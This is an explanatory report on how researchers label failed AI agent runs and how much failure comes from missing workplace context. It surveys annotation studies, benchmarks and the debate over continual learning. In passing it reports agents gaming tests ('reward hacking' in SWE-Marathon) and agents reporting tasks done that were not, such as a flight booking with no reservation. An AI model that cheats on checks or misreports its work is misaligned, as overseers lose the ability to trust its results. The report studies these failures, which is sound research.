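# Failure taxonomies of AI agent runs and how much failure comes from missing context

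## Agent runs, failure labels and the question of missing context

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to work through a task, running commands, opening files or web pages, reading the results and choosing its next action. Agents often fail, usually leaving a step-by-step record of the attempt. Several research groups have read hundreds of these records and labelled each with a reason for the failure, mainly to help developers fix their systems. The labels are also relevant to a wider dispute about why agents fall short of human workers, particularly how many of their failures come from not knowing things that anyone would know after a few months in the same workplace.

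Take an invented example. The owner of a small shop asks an agent to add up the March orders and save the total in a file called totals.txt. The record might run like this:

1. The agent lists the folder. The output shows three files: orders_february.csv, orders_march.csv and notes.txt.
2. It opens orders_march.csv. The output is a table of 212 orders, each with a number, a date, an amount and a status, which is either "S" or "H".
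3. It writes that the total is the sum of the amount column and runs a one-line script. The output is 48,310.
4. It saves 48,310 in totals.txt and reports that the job is done.

The right figure was 45,960. In this shop "H" means an order is on hold until the customer's credit clears, and the bookkeeper always leaves those orders out.

### What annotators label

To do any of this, the model needed a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gave it tools, assembled its input at each step and ran the loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) that testing "an agent" means testing the scaffold and the model together. The scaffold can greatly affect the results. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models under three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Google's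 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks under one scaffold and 40% under another.

A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The four steps above are a very short one. The median failed run in Zhao and colleagues' data had 27 steps, and some trajectories are far longer. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents that talk to one another. The trajectories they used to build their categories averaged over 15,000 lines of text.

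A run counts as failed when its result does not pass the task's test, whatever the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. Sometimes the test is at fault. In a problem Anthropic describes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test checks one particular place, so an agent can do everything right and still fail. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a bad step and "failure" for the final outcome. Of the successful runs they studied, 71% had recovered from at least one error.

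To compare failures across runs, researchers sort them into failure modes, which are named types such as repeating a step or misreading a command's output. A taxonomy is a set of failure modes, usually grouped under a few headings. Its codebook contains the written definitions and the rules annotators use to assign labels. Cemri and colleagues first read 150 trajectories without predefined categories. Then three annotators separately labelled the same five trajectories, discussed their disagreements, and reworded, added, merged or dropped definitions. They went through three such rounds. The usual measure of success is Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) describes as the agreement that remains after removing the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means that two annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than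 expected by chance.

Some failure modes identify a cause more closely than others. "Step repetition", one of the most common modes in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, describes what is visible in the trajectory. The label applies whether the agent lost track of its own work or lacked a fact it needed to move on. Zhao and colleagues instead label what triggered the error, such as a forgotten requirement or a gap in knowledge. Labels like these are much easier to use when studying missing context.

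A failed run may contain several errors, so annotators also have to decide which step to label. They look for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, but the studies define it slightly differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they take the earliest. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of 170 failed runs, uses the first failure from which the run could not recover. Zhao and colleagues mark the error that decided the outcome, judged in hindsight over the whole trajectory. They also mark the step after which the agent never got back on course, and note that "unrecoverable" here means only that they saw no recovery.

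In the shop example, all three definitions probably point to step 3, where the agent added up every order regardless of status. But an annotator could argue for step 2 if notes.txt explained the status codes and the agent overlooked the explanation. A strict reader of the *AgentRx* definition could choose step 4, because the agent could still have redone the sum before it stopped.

These moments can be many steps apart in real runs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if the command had worked. The annotators judged that by step 6 the run could no longer be saved. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the whole site was already in the wrong place.

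### The argument from learning on the job

Much of the interest in missing context comes from the argument that language models don't get better at a job the way people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview show on AI, made this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for the show, such as tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and drafting essays passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, but was more bothered that they didn't improve. He argued that a human editor gets much better over six months by noticing small things and working out what the audience likes, whereas a model starts every session with the same abilities and the user can only rewrite its instructions.

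Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. He grants that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs himself, the model's suggestions for the next ones got better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because systems that cannot build up context cannot work as actual employees.

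A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers freeze the weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview of the dispute from early 2026, explains that a chatbot's apparent memory is a separate store of text that the model can read like an attached file. Updating the weights during use is risky, partly because new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

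Patel was later more specific about what a model misses in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026): how everything in an organisation fits together, how to work with its infrastructure and people, and what commonly goes wrong there. He also repeats a common remark among employers that new staff take six months or more to become net productive. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he predicts that once models learn at work, changing supplier will be like firing an employee who has months of context and training a new one from scratch.

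Patel has in mind a deployed learner, an agent that keeps what it learns from one job to the next in the same workplace. People disagree about how to build one. Patel thinks that the weights have to change and that notes passed from session to session will never be enough. He also sets out the opposing case, that a model's input may grow long enough to hold six months of work without any change to the weights. The mechanism matters less for the study of failures than one might expect. The bookkeeper's rule about "H" fits in a sentence, and an agent that had kept that sentence from February, by whatever means, could have got March right.

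Patel's saxophone example is harder to test, because his argument covers skill and taste as well as facts. A pass-or-fail test is much better at detecting a missing fact than a missing sense of what an audience enjoys, so failure labels can test only part of his claim.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and thought it quite plausible that it was the limiting factor for Patel's podcast chores, but he expected other limits to matter more for most useful tasks. His example was software engineering, where agents at the time could not match humans who had three hours to work. He wrote that the agents usually fell short because they were bad agents or "generally dumb/confused". A person with only three hours for a task has little time to learn how a workplace operates, so it is hard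 to attribute that gap to the agent's lack of experience there.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is dismissive of continual learning for another reason. He expects that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find irresistible but don't need to solve. His prediction is about the remedy, and it leaves open how many of today's failures come from missing context.

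Zhao and colleagues describe a run that fits Greenblatt's diagnosis well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a given location. It began its command with sudo, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and got an error because sudo was not installed. Although the error said that sudo could not be found, the agent treated this as a permission problem and, after a few more attempts, created the folder somewhere else. Interpreting the error correctly does not require six months of experience at a company.

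### What the two views predict

If Patel is right, a good share of decisive errors should happen because the agent lacks facts that colleagues know or that emerged from earlier work, and supplying those facts should turn many failed runs into successful ones. The share should be higher on tasks from real workplaces than on self-contained puzzles. It should probably also rise as models improve, since better reasoning can't reliably recover a rule that the bookkeeper never wrote down. If Greenblatt is right, annotators should mostly find that the agent already had the information it needed or could have obtained it with one command, and supplying extra facts should make few failed runs succeed.

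The published labels may support Greenblatt less than they first appear to. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information. They conclude that agents more often misuse information than lack the ability to do the task. But more than half of that 57.9%, or 30.7% of all the failures, are what they call false premises, where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. They count the information as available because the agent could have checked, although a deployed learner might not have needed to. The sudo run is one of their examples, and an agent that had worked on that machine the week before might have known that sudo was missing and that ordinary commands worked without it.

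The shop example has the same ambiguity. If only the bookkeeper knew the rule about "H", the agent lacked information that a new employee would learn in the first week or two. If notes.txt spelled out the rule, the agent only had to read the file. If the owner had put the rule in the request, the agent overlooked it. The agent's four steps could be identical in all three cases, and an annotator might well label the first two "false premise". To count how many failures come from missing context, we therefore have to sort failures by where the needed information was, which a published label often does not show.

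Test design also makes it harder to use benchmark failures against Patel. Anthropic advises test designers to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. This is sensible for measuring ability, but following it removes the unwritten rules that take a new employee months to pick up. A low share of failures from missing context on such a test is therefore only weak evidence about agents at work.

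The labelled datasets also mostly cover models from 2024 to early 2026, which newer models have surpassed. Cemri and colleagues' runs come largely from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues built most of their agent teams on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The runs in Zhao and colleagues' study date from May 2025 onward, and no pairing of model and scaffold passed more than 45% of the tasks. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing real software, had risen from 40% to over 80% in a year. Many of the labelled failures would probably not recur with a current model, and the mix of causes among the rest may differ.

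## Deciding whether a failure counts as missing context

To sort failures by where the needed information was, an annotator starts from the decisive error, names the fact or requirement that would have prevented it, and works through these questions in order, stopping at the first yes:

1. Was the task itself at fault, because its success test was wrong or demanded something stated nowhere? If so, it is a defective task.
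2. Was the information in the agent's input before the error, and did the agent ignore, misread or forget it? Then it is unused information.
3. Could the agent have found it during the run, with its tools or by asking? Then it is unsought information.
4. Was it a general public fact, such as how the PostgreSQL database takes its settings? Then the failure is a public knowledge gap.
5. Did only people or earlier work hold it, out of the agent's reach? Then it is private context.

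If the answer to every question is no, or if no missing fact would explain the error, it is a reasoning or execution failure. The agent had taken in the information it needed but got the logic, arithmetic or operation wrong.

The order matters because some facts fit two categories. A rule that only a colleague knows counts as unsought information if the agent could have asked that colleague, and so does a public fact in a manual the agent could have opened. This keeps the private context category small. Otherwise, anyone who shares Greenblatt's view would fairly object that the agent only had to ask.

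The narrow share is the fraction of all failures that fall under private context. The wide share adds failures from public knowledge gaps and unsought information, but only where experience would have supplied the missing fact. Suppose 8 of 100 failures come from private context, 15 from public knowledge gaps and 30 from unsought information. Suppose an agent with a few months in the job would already have known the missing fact in 10 of the public cases and 12 of the unsought ones. The narrow share is then 8% and the wide share is 30% (8 + 10 + 12). Published datasets rarely show what an agent would have encountered on earlier jobs, so an analyst usually has to guess the 10 and the 12. Counting all 45 public and unsought failures gives an upper limit of 53% for the wide share.

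### One release rule in seven variants

A software team never releases its billing program in the last two working days of a month, because the finance department is closing the books. The rule isn't in the team's documentation. On Thursday, 30 April, someone asks an agent to release version 4.2. The agent runs the tests, which pass, and publishes the release, which disrupts the closing of the books. Small changes to this example change how the failure is classified.

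| What happens in the run | Class |
|---|---|
| Only two engineers know the rule, and the agent has no way to contact them. | Private context |
| The agent has a chat tool, and one of the two engineers is online. | Unsought information |
| Someone explained the rule in a January chat thread that the agent could have searched. | Unsought information |
| The request includes the rule, and the agent releases anyway. | Unused information |
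| The request includes the rule, so the agent schedules the release for 12:01 a.m. on 1 May. It doesn't know that the widely used scheduling tool works in UTC, and it has no manual. The release goes out at 8:01 p.m. on 30 April, New York time. | Public knowledge gap |
| The request includes the rule. The agent lists the remaining working days correctly and miscounts them. | Reasoning or execution |
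| The team has no such rule and the release works, but the test rejects it for lacking the label "v4.2", which nobody asked for or uses. | Defective task |

The same missing rule can be private context in one setting and a defect in the task in another, so the two categories are less distinct than they look in the table. A benchmark designer could build the same job, write a test that enforces the month-end rule, and leave the rule out of every file and every simulated colleague's script. That task is defective because nobody in the simulation knows the rule. In the real team, the rule is private context because the engineers know it and would explain it to a new colleague. A designer who follows Anthropic's advice would fix the benchmark by adding the rule to the request.

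Whether an agent can get a piece of information depends on its scaffold as well as the workplace. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five critical pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The answers existed only in a registry, which an agent could reach by asking a simulated colleague a well-aimed question. The benchmark includes only tasks that its reference models passed at most 5% of the time without this option. Failures from these gaps count as private context when the agent can't ask, and as unsought information when it can. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Adding a chat tool can therefore greatly reduce the narrow share even though most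 runs still fail.

It seems reasonable to count a fact as askable only if someone who knew it would probably have replied before the agent had to act. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can resolve a missing requirement by searching existing records or by asking a human, who is shared among many tasks and only sometimes available.

### What a deployed learner would gain

Experience helps most directly when the agent lacks private context. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on tasks designed to depend on something from an earlier task. Agents succeeded in 3–10% of them without the earlier task and in 97–100% with it in the conversation, provided that the experience was still valid. When the experience was out of date, success was 46% after one earlier task of the same kind and 26% after ten, so a longer history made things worse. Because the tasks were designed to require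 experience, these figures show how much it helps when it is missing, but not how often it is missing in ordinary work.

Time with a team helps an agent with public facts only when it needs the same fact again. An agent that ran into the UTC problem in March would probably avoid it in April, but months with the team would not prepare it for a tool it had never used. A better-trained model could also close these gaps for every user at once, which is a good reason to keep public facts out of the narrow share.

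Information the agent didn't look for is harder to judge, because memory may only replace a search the agent would have made anyway. *CoReMem* (2026) describes a note from one coding task that records where to look and what to check. On the next task in the same code, the agent uses the note and skips its usual exploration. This can save a lot of money without preventing many failures. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that kept notes between tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, cost 43.7% less per task, but its success rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

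Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *REM* (2026), agents solved 23 of 99 tasks without memory and 22–24 with summaries or full records of earlier runs, even when the researchers picked out the relevant record. The paper's own memory method raised the success rate from 24.9% to 27.6%, a difference that could be chance. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) counted 383 runs in which the agent made helpful use of a memory, but 67.9% of these were on tasks the agent always solved without memory. On tasks it never solved without memory, 73 of the 79 runs with helpful use still failed.

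So probably only a minority of unsought cases belong in the wide share, at least in coding. The reason to include one is strongest when nothing would have prompted a newcomer to look. For example, the request to release version 4.2 contains no hint of a month-end rule, so even a careful agent might never search for one.

Experience does little to prevent failures where the agent had the information but didn't use it, because an agent that overlooks a rule in its request can also overlook it in its notes. Experience may prevent a few execution errors if the agent has saved a script that works. If the task is defective, an agent could learn only the quirks of the test.

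### How published distinctions compare

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "insufficient context", where essential information is missing from the model's input, from "context miss", where the agent overlooks information it already has. By these definitions, the test is whether the information was in the input, but the paper's diagnostic program, AgentScope, detects insufficient context only if the agent claims that something is missing, for instance by writing that the answer cannot be determined. A judge model then checks that the information is absent.

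The agent that released version 4.2 made no such claim. Most failures from private context are probably like this, because an agent that has never heard of a rule has no reason to report that the rule is missing. AgentScope might classify the release as "wrong context", which includes acting on an ambiguous request without asking, or it might find no problem with the context. AgentScope doesn't check whether the agent could have looked the information up, so "insufficient context" can cover unsought, public and private facts.

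The 303 labelled runs of Bi and colleagues also can't show what share of naturally occurring failures comes from missing context, because the researchers created these runs by inserting ten types of failure into successful runs in roughly equal numbers. AgentScope identified the type correctly in at most 46% of the labelled runs.

*AgentRx* has a useful checklist for its category "under-specified user intent". The annotator must name a specific missing item, such as a date or an account number, and confirm that it was absent from everything the agent had seen. But the last item on the checklist is satisfied whether the agent went ahead without the information or failed to ask for it, so the category mixes unsought information with private context. It accounts for 33.3% of the failures on τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated shopper, and 19% in a system that diagnoses cloud-service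 incidents, but none in the other two groups of runs. An agent on τ-bench can question the shopper, so most of the 33.3% is probably unsought information.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) looked only at information the agent could have discovered. They built 205 scenarios around iPhone actions, each with a simple request and some unstated requirements. Two independent experts checked that these requirements reflected shared expectations rather than one author's habits, which is a sensible guard against defective tasks. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

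To find out why models failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some requirements but not all. They focused on cases where the agent could have found the missing information using the actions available to it. The agents could not ask the user questions. In one scenario, a user wants captions for a lecture that is playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings. Most agents turned on captions on the phone without making the single call that would have shown where the lecture was playing, so the failure clearly counts as unsought information.

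Other omissions are harder to classify without the full trajectory. When two people wanted to share a pair of earphones, 89% of the models combined the left and right channels, but only 11% also centred the volume balance. One call returns both settings, so an agent that left the balance unchanged may have seen the setting and not used it, or may never have looked it up.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected cases in a way that makes the narrow share of these 156 runs close to zero, regardless of the true figure for phone assistants. They acknowledge one doubtful case, in which the agent has to choose a caption language for a phone set to Swahili. It must know that the captioning feature doesn't support Swahili and that British English is the expected substitute in Kenya. They say this may test knowledge of Apple's software, which would make it a public knowledge gap.

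Their analysis also suggests a workable standard for what an agent "could have found". For each failure, they identified the smallest set of extra steps that would have led to success. In the release example, it is fair to expect the agent to search the chat once for "billing release", but not to read four years of messages.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating information the agent didn't use from information it didn't seek. They sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini from each of two simulated environments and checked whether the necessary information had reached the agent before the faulty action. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent had overlooked information in 67% of the failures and had never obtained it in 27%. In AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, the figures were 33% and 37%. For AppWorld, they labelled a failure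 as a reasoning error only if the agent had observed everything it needed. They had no category for information the agent couldn't reach, so these samples can't show a narrow share either.

Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that steps in before any action that changes something, points out facts in the record and looks up missing ones. GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Nothing carried over from earlier tasks, so many of these failures could be fixed without experience.

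### Forgotten requirements, assumptions and lost facts

A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. The scaffold then replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may leave out a requirement. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* using ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate an existing program while obeying three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

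When such an agent breaks a rule, it no longer has the rule. The failure still counts as unused information, because the user supplied the rule during the run and the remedy is to keep it in the input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests both whether a side requirement survives the summary and whether the model then follows it, and a failure at either point belongs in this class. If the user instead gave the rule in last week's session and nothing carried over, the rule is a product of earlier work and counts as private context, unless the agent could have opened the old session or asked for the rule again.

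An unverified assumption can belong to several classes, as with the "H" orders in the shop example. Under the codebook of *AgentHabit* (2026), annotators find the first missing fact that could change the result, then record whether the agent asked, flagged an assumption or treated the assumption as established. Finding the missing fact is the right start, but the agent's response doesn't show where that fact was.

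Agents often act without the information they need, even when they are free to ask for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let models either act or request information. GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 94.6% in a simulated online shop and 36.7% in a simulated science environment. A confident guess is therefore poor evidence of whether the missing fact was available. Zhao and colleagues' category for misused information, "epistemic" errors, covers both facts the agent had but didn't use and facts it never looked for. Where neither the trajectory nor the environment shows which it was, it is better to leave the run unclassified and report a range.

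A model may also fail to recall a fact it learned in training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recover 40–65% of the stored facts they did not know directly.

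A fact that the model learned in training but failed to recall during the run was never in the agent's input, so it is not unused information. If the agent could not have looked it up, it is a public knowledge gap, and a note from an earlier job would help just as it would if the model had never learned the fact. But a little more reasoning during the run might have helped too, so these cases are weak support for Patel. An annotator can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the model failed to recall the fact or never learned it. One check is to ask the same model the bare question several times outside the run, since consistently correct answers would suggest a failure of recall. This problem largely doesn't affect the narrow share, because a team's unwritten rule is unlikely to have been in the training data.

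## Collecting failed runs and labelling them

The published share of failures in each category depends on how annotators classify each failure, which runs researchers collect and discard, how many labels they give each run, and what total they divide by. Three datasets made very different choices.

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each failure, annotators named one agent and one step as responsible and explained why in plain language. The dataset has no failure categories, so anyone who wants percentages by cause has to classify the explanations first. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every error in 148 runs, 841 errors in all, without singling out a decisive one. For *AgentRx*, annotators marked all the failures in a run and then gave the decisive failure one of nine categories.

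| | Who&When | TRAIL | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 184 failed runs | 148 runs, 841 errors | 170 failed runs (115 in the first version) |
| Annotators | Three experts, three rounds | Four annotators, then four rounds of checking | Three annotators |
| Labels | One agent, one step and a written reason per run | Category, location, evidence and impact (low, medium or high) for every error | One of nine categories per run, plus a list of the other failures |
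| Decisive step | Earliest error whose correction would have saved the run | None | First failure from which the run did not recover |

Sources give different sizes for the *AgentRx* dataset because it grew. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, the post announcing its release, and the *AgentRx* abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site both give 115 runs from three groups of tasks. The later revision of the paper has 170: 39 from τ-bench, 42 from Flash (the system for cloud-service incidents), 44 from Magentic-One (a team of agents for web and file tasks) and 45 from two earlier datasets. The first three groups therefore grew from 115 runs to 125. The revision also uses the number 115 for something unrelated, the τ-bench tasks that produced the 39 failures. All versions share the nine categories, and the *AgentRx* code adds a tenth label, "inconclusive", for runs with too little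 evidence.

### Choosing tasks and agents

A category's share of failures can change with the mix of tasks, even if the labels stay the same. In the three original groups of *AgentRx*, under-specified intent accounts for 21 of 125 failures, or 17%. None of the 45 added runs has this label, so its share of the full dataset is 12%. Safety filters and access restrictions account for 20.5% of the Magentic-One failures but none of those on τ-bench or Flash.

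*PrefixGuard* (2026) samples 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks, which is sensible for comparing them. But Terminal-Bench produced 59% of the 3,946 available failures and makes up only 25% of the sample, so a percentage over all 500 sampled runs would need reweighting to represent the full set.

Long runs take a long time to read, so datasets tend to leave them out. Zhang and colleagues included only 30 Magentic-One runs on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, in their Who&When dataset because the long logs were hard to annotate. Of the dataset's 184 runs, 126 come from agent teams that a program assembled and have at most ten steps. Who&When therefore probably under-represents runs in which an agent forgets something it read fifty steps earlier.

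TRAIL's runs come from a web-research team and a coding agent. Deshpande and colleagues deliberately made errors more likely in the coding runs by adding limits on output length and instructions to explore. In one recorded error, the agent printed a full output when the instructions allowed 500 characters. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of errors in the dataset, and some may well come from the added rules. Four of the 148 runs contain no errors, which suggests the researchers did not select only failures.

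The datasets also overlap. All 44 Magentic-One runs in *AgentRx* come from Who&When, and of the 45 added runs, 10 come from Who&When and 35 from Cemri and colleagues' dataset. Pooling the published figures would therefore count some failures twice.

### Throwing out broken runs

Some runs fail before the agent does anything, for example because the sandbox crashes or the model provider cuts the connection. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excludes about 27% of all trials for such reasons. It keeps runs that hit the time limit because the test can still grade whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of these runs pass.

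Excluding some failed runs raises the percentages reported for the remaining categories. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 software tasks that take agents several hours, started with 746 failed runs. The researchers dropped 141 in which the agent never started and 79 in which the evidence did not support a confident label. The largest category, code that did not work, has 219 runs, which is 41.6% of the remaining 526 failures but 29.4% of the original 746.

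The 141 runs contain no agent behaviour to label, so dropping them is easy to defend. Dropping the 79 is riskier for a study of missing context, because private context often isn't visible in the trajectory. Keeping such runs as "unknown" would be better, and would put the largest category at 36.2%.

Other studies handle connection problems and timeouts differently. *AgentRx* keeps connection problems as a category called "system failure", which accounts for 14.3% of the Flash failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops runs that failed only because one search service always timed out. In the remaining runs, annotators count every repeat of a failed query as the agent's error.

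*ReCast* (2026) removes runs without a usable answer, which may include agents that stopped because they lacked something they needed. It also removes duplicate answers to the same task from the same setup, which could considerably reduce the share of failures attributed to missing private context. An agent that doesn't know the shop's rule about "H" orders will probably report 48,310 every time, so ten such failures would be reduced to one, while ten arithmetic slips that gave different answers would all remain.

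### From open coding to a codebook

Researchers often begin with open coding, reading a pilot sample without fixed categories, as Cemri and colleagues did. In *AgentRx*, three annotators went through runs step by step. For each failure, they recorded the step, a short description close to the run's text, and a reason. They reused descriptions that fitted new cases, merged related ones into broader categories, and refined the definitions as they went.

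*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) relies more on categories written in advance. Its 88 categories came from an initial reading of failed runs and from earlier studies, and they included failures that the researchers expected but had not yet seen. Ten of the 88 never occurred. Unused categories do little harm, but annotators have to mislabel a failure if its category is missing.

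Deshpande and colleagues mostly support TRAIL's categories with earlier research. The categories include poor retrieval, misread tool output and missing access keys, but none covers failures caused by not knowing a rule that only a colleague knows. An annotator would have to label such a failure as something else, perhaps a misunderstanding of the task, so the dataset would show no failures from missing private context even if there were many.

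A codebook also needs rules for failures that fit two categories. *AgentRx* uses yes-or-no questions. If the agent departed from a correct plan, the failure is labelled plan adherence, and if the plan itself was wrong, it is labelled a mismatch between intent and plan. In *SWE-Marathon*, any sign of cheating overrides the other labels, and 15.4% of the failures are labelled "reward hacking". That label would also cover an agent that cheated because it could not find a specification, and the results would not show that it lacked information.

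Some categories describe how a run ended but, like "step repetition", don't identify a cause. In the same study, two such categories, code that did not work and running out of time, make up 73% of the failures. Of 83 timeouts the researchers examined, 63 came from a single scaffold, under which 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call. Timeouts may therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

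### Which error gets the label

When a run contains several errors, the rule for choosing which one to label can change both the step and the category recorded for the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* labels the first mistake, even in runs that later recover and succeed. This suits its aim of measuring recovery, but it would inflate the share of causes that agents easily recover from. *DCFA* (2026) describes another rule, used in the AgentErrorBench dataset, of choosing mistakes that set off a chain of distorted reasoning.

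*AgentRx* reports a Magentic-One run in which two labelling rules lead to different steps. Who&When labels an error from which the coordinating agent recovered by handing the job from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent. The *AgentRx* annotators chose a later step, where the coordinator made up a file or its location and the run could no longer succeed.

The last visible problem can be even more misleading. In another run, the *AgentRx* diagnostic program attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agents at step 51. The annotators attributed it to the coordinator's false assumption that a PDF had downloaded, which its plan depended on.

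A failed run may not have a single decisive error. *DoVer* (2025) notes that some systems abandon a plan and start again, so one run can contain several attempts, each with its own decisive error.

The written instructions for Who&When also differ slightly from its definition, which takes the earliest decisive error. Under the instructions, Zhang and colleagues' annotators first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. If one agent makes a small but fatal mistake and another makes a worse one later, the definition and the instructions lead to different steps. The annotators also had to choose an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, so if a team failed because no agent could have known a rule, they would still have to blame one of them.

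### Counting runs, labels or steps

Studies that record several errors per run have to choose whether to count runs, operations or errors. In TRAIL, 97% of the runs contain an error, but only 29% of the logged operations do. Counting errors gives trivial ones the same weight as fatal ones. About 44% of the errors in TRAIL's largest group, formatting and instruction-following, are rated low-impact. Keeping only high-impact errors would help, although a high-impact error doesn't always decide the outcome.

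Runs with many errors dominate such counts. In *AgentRx*, the annotators marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, 55 in the Flash runs and 52 in the τ-bench runs. Magentic-One accounts for 35% of the runs in these three groups but 73% of the marked failures.

*SWE-Marathon* gives an extreme example of how much results can depend on whether each failure gets one label or several. "Poor self-verification" is the main label for only 4.0% of its 526 failures, but the paper also records secondary signals, and 99.6% of the failures show signs that the agent had not checked its work properly. Almost every failed agent could have caught its mistake by testing better, but poor testing was rarely the main reason for the mistake.

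An invented example shows how this affects missing context. An agent fails at ten office tasks, and annotators agree on every error, its class and which error was decisive in each run.

| Run | Errors in order | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | private | private |
| 2 | unused, private | private |
| 3 | private, execution | execution |
| 4 | private, unused | unused |
| 5 | unused, unused, unused, unused, execution | first unused |
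| 6 | unused, unused | first unused |
| 7 | unsought, unused, unused, execution | unsought |
| 8 | unsought, execution | unsought |
| 9 | execution | execution |
| 10 | unused, execution, unused, execution | first execution |

"Private" stands for private context, and "execution" for reasoning or execution failures. The same ten runs give these shares:

| Counting rule | Private | Unsought | Unused | Execution |
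|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error of each run | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| First error of each run | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Runs with at least one such error | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| All 25 errors | 16% | 8% | 48% | 28% |

The figure for private context ranges from 16% to 40%, even though nobody disagrees about any of the errors. The third row adds up to 180% because one run can count in several columns. It also overstates how much experience would fix. In run 3, for example, the agent saves a report in a folder that the team no longer uses, which does no harm, and then gets the total wrong. Knowing about the folder would not have prevented the failure. The last row understates how much experience would fix, because run 5 supplies a fifth of all the errors, mostly by repeating one mistake.

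The narrow share corresponds to the first row. If a dataset publishes only one of the other rows, finding the narrow share requires re-examining the runs.

### What annotators get to see

In the shop example, an annotator who saw only the trajectory would probably find nothing wrong with it because, like the agent, they wouldn't know that some orders don't count. They could learn this only from the correct total. Withholding the reference answer therefore makes failures caused by missing private context especially hard to spot.

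Showing annotators the answer can distort labels in another way. Once they know the rule, the "H" in the file looks like an obvious clue that the agent should have followed up. They may label the failure as "unsought information" even if nobody was available to explain the letter.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reference answer helped language models find the decisive step. When GPT-4o read the short runs one step at a time, it picked the same step as the human annotators in 25.5% of cases with the answer and 15.3% without. On the Magentic-One runs, it did slightly worse with the answer (7.0%) than without (8.8%). The researchers' figures show that the answer helped in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that it helped in every case.

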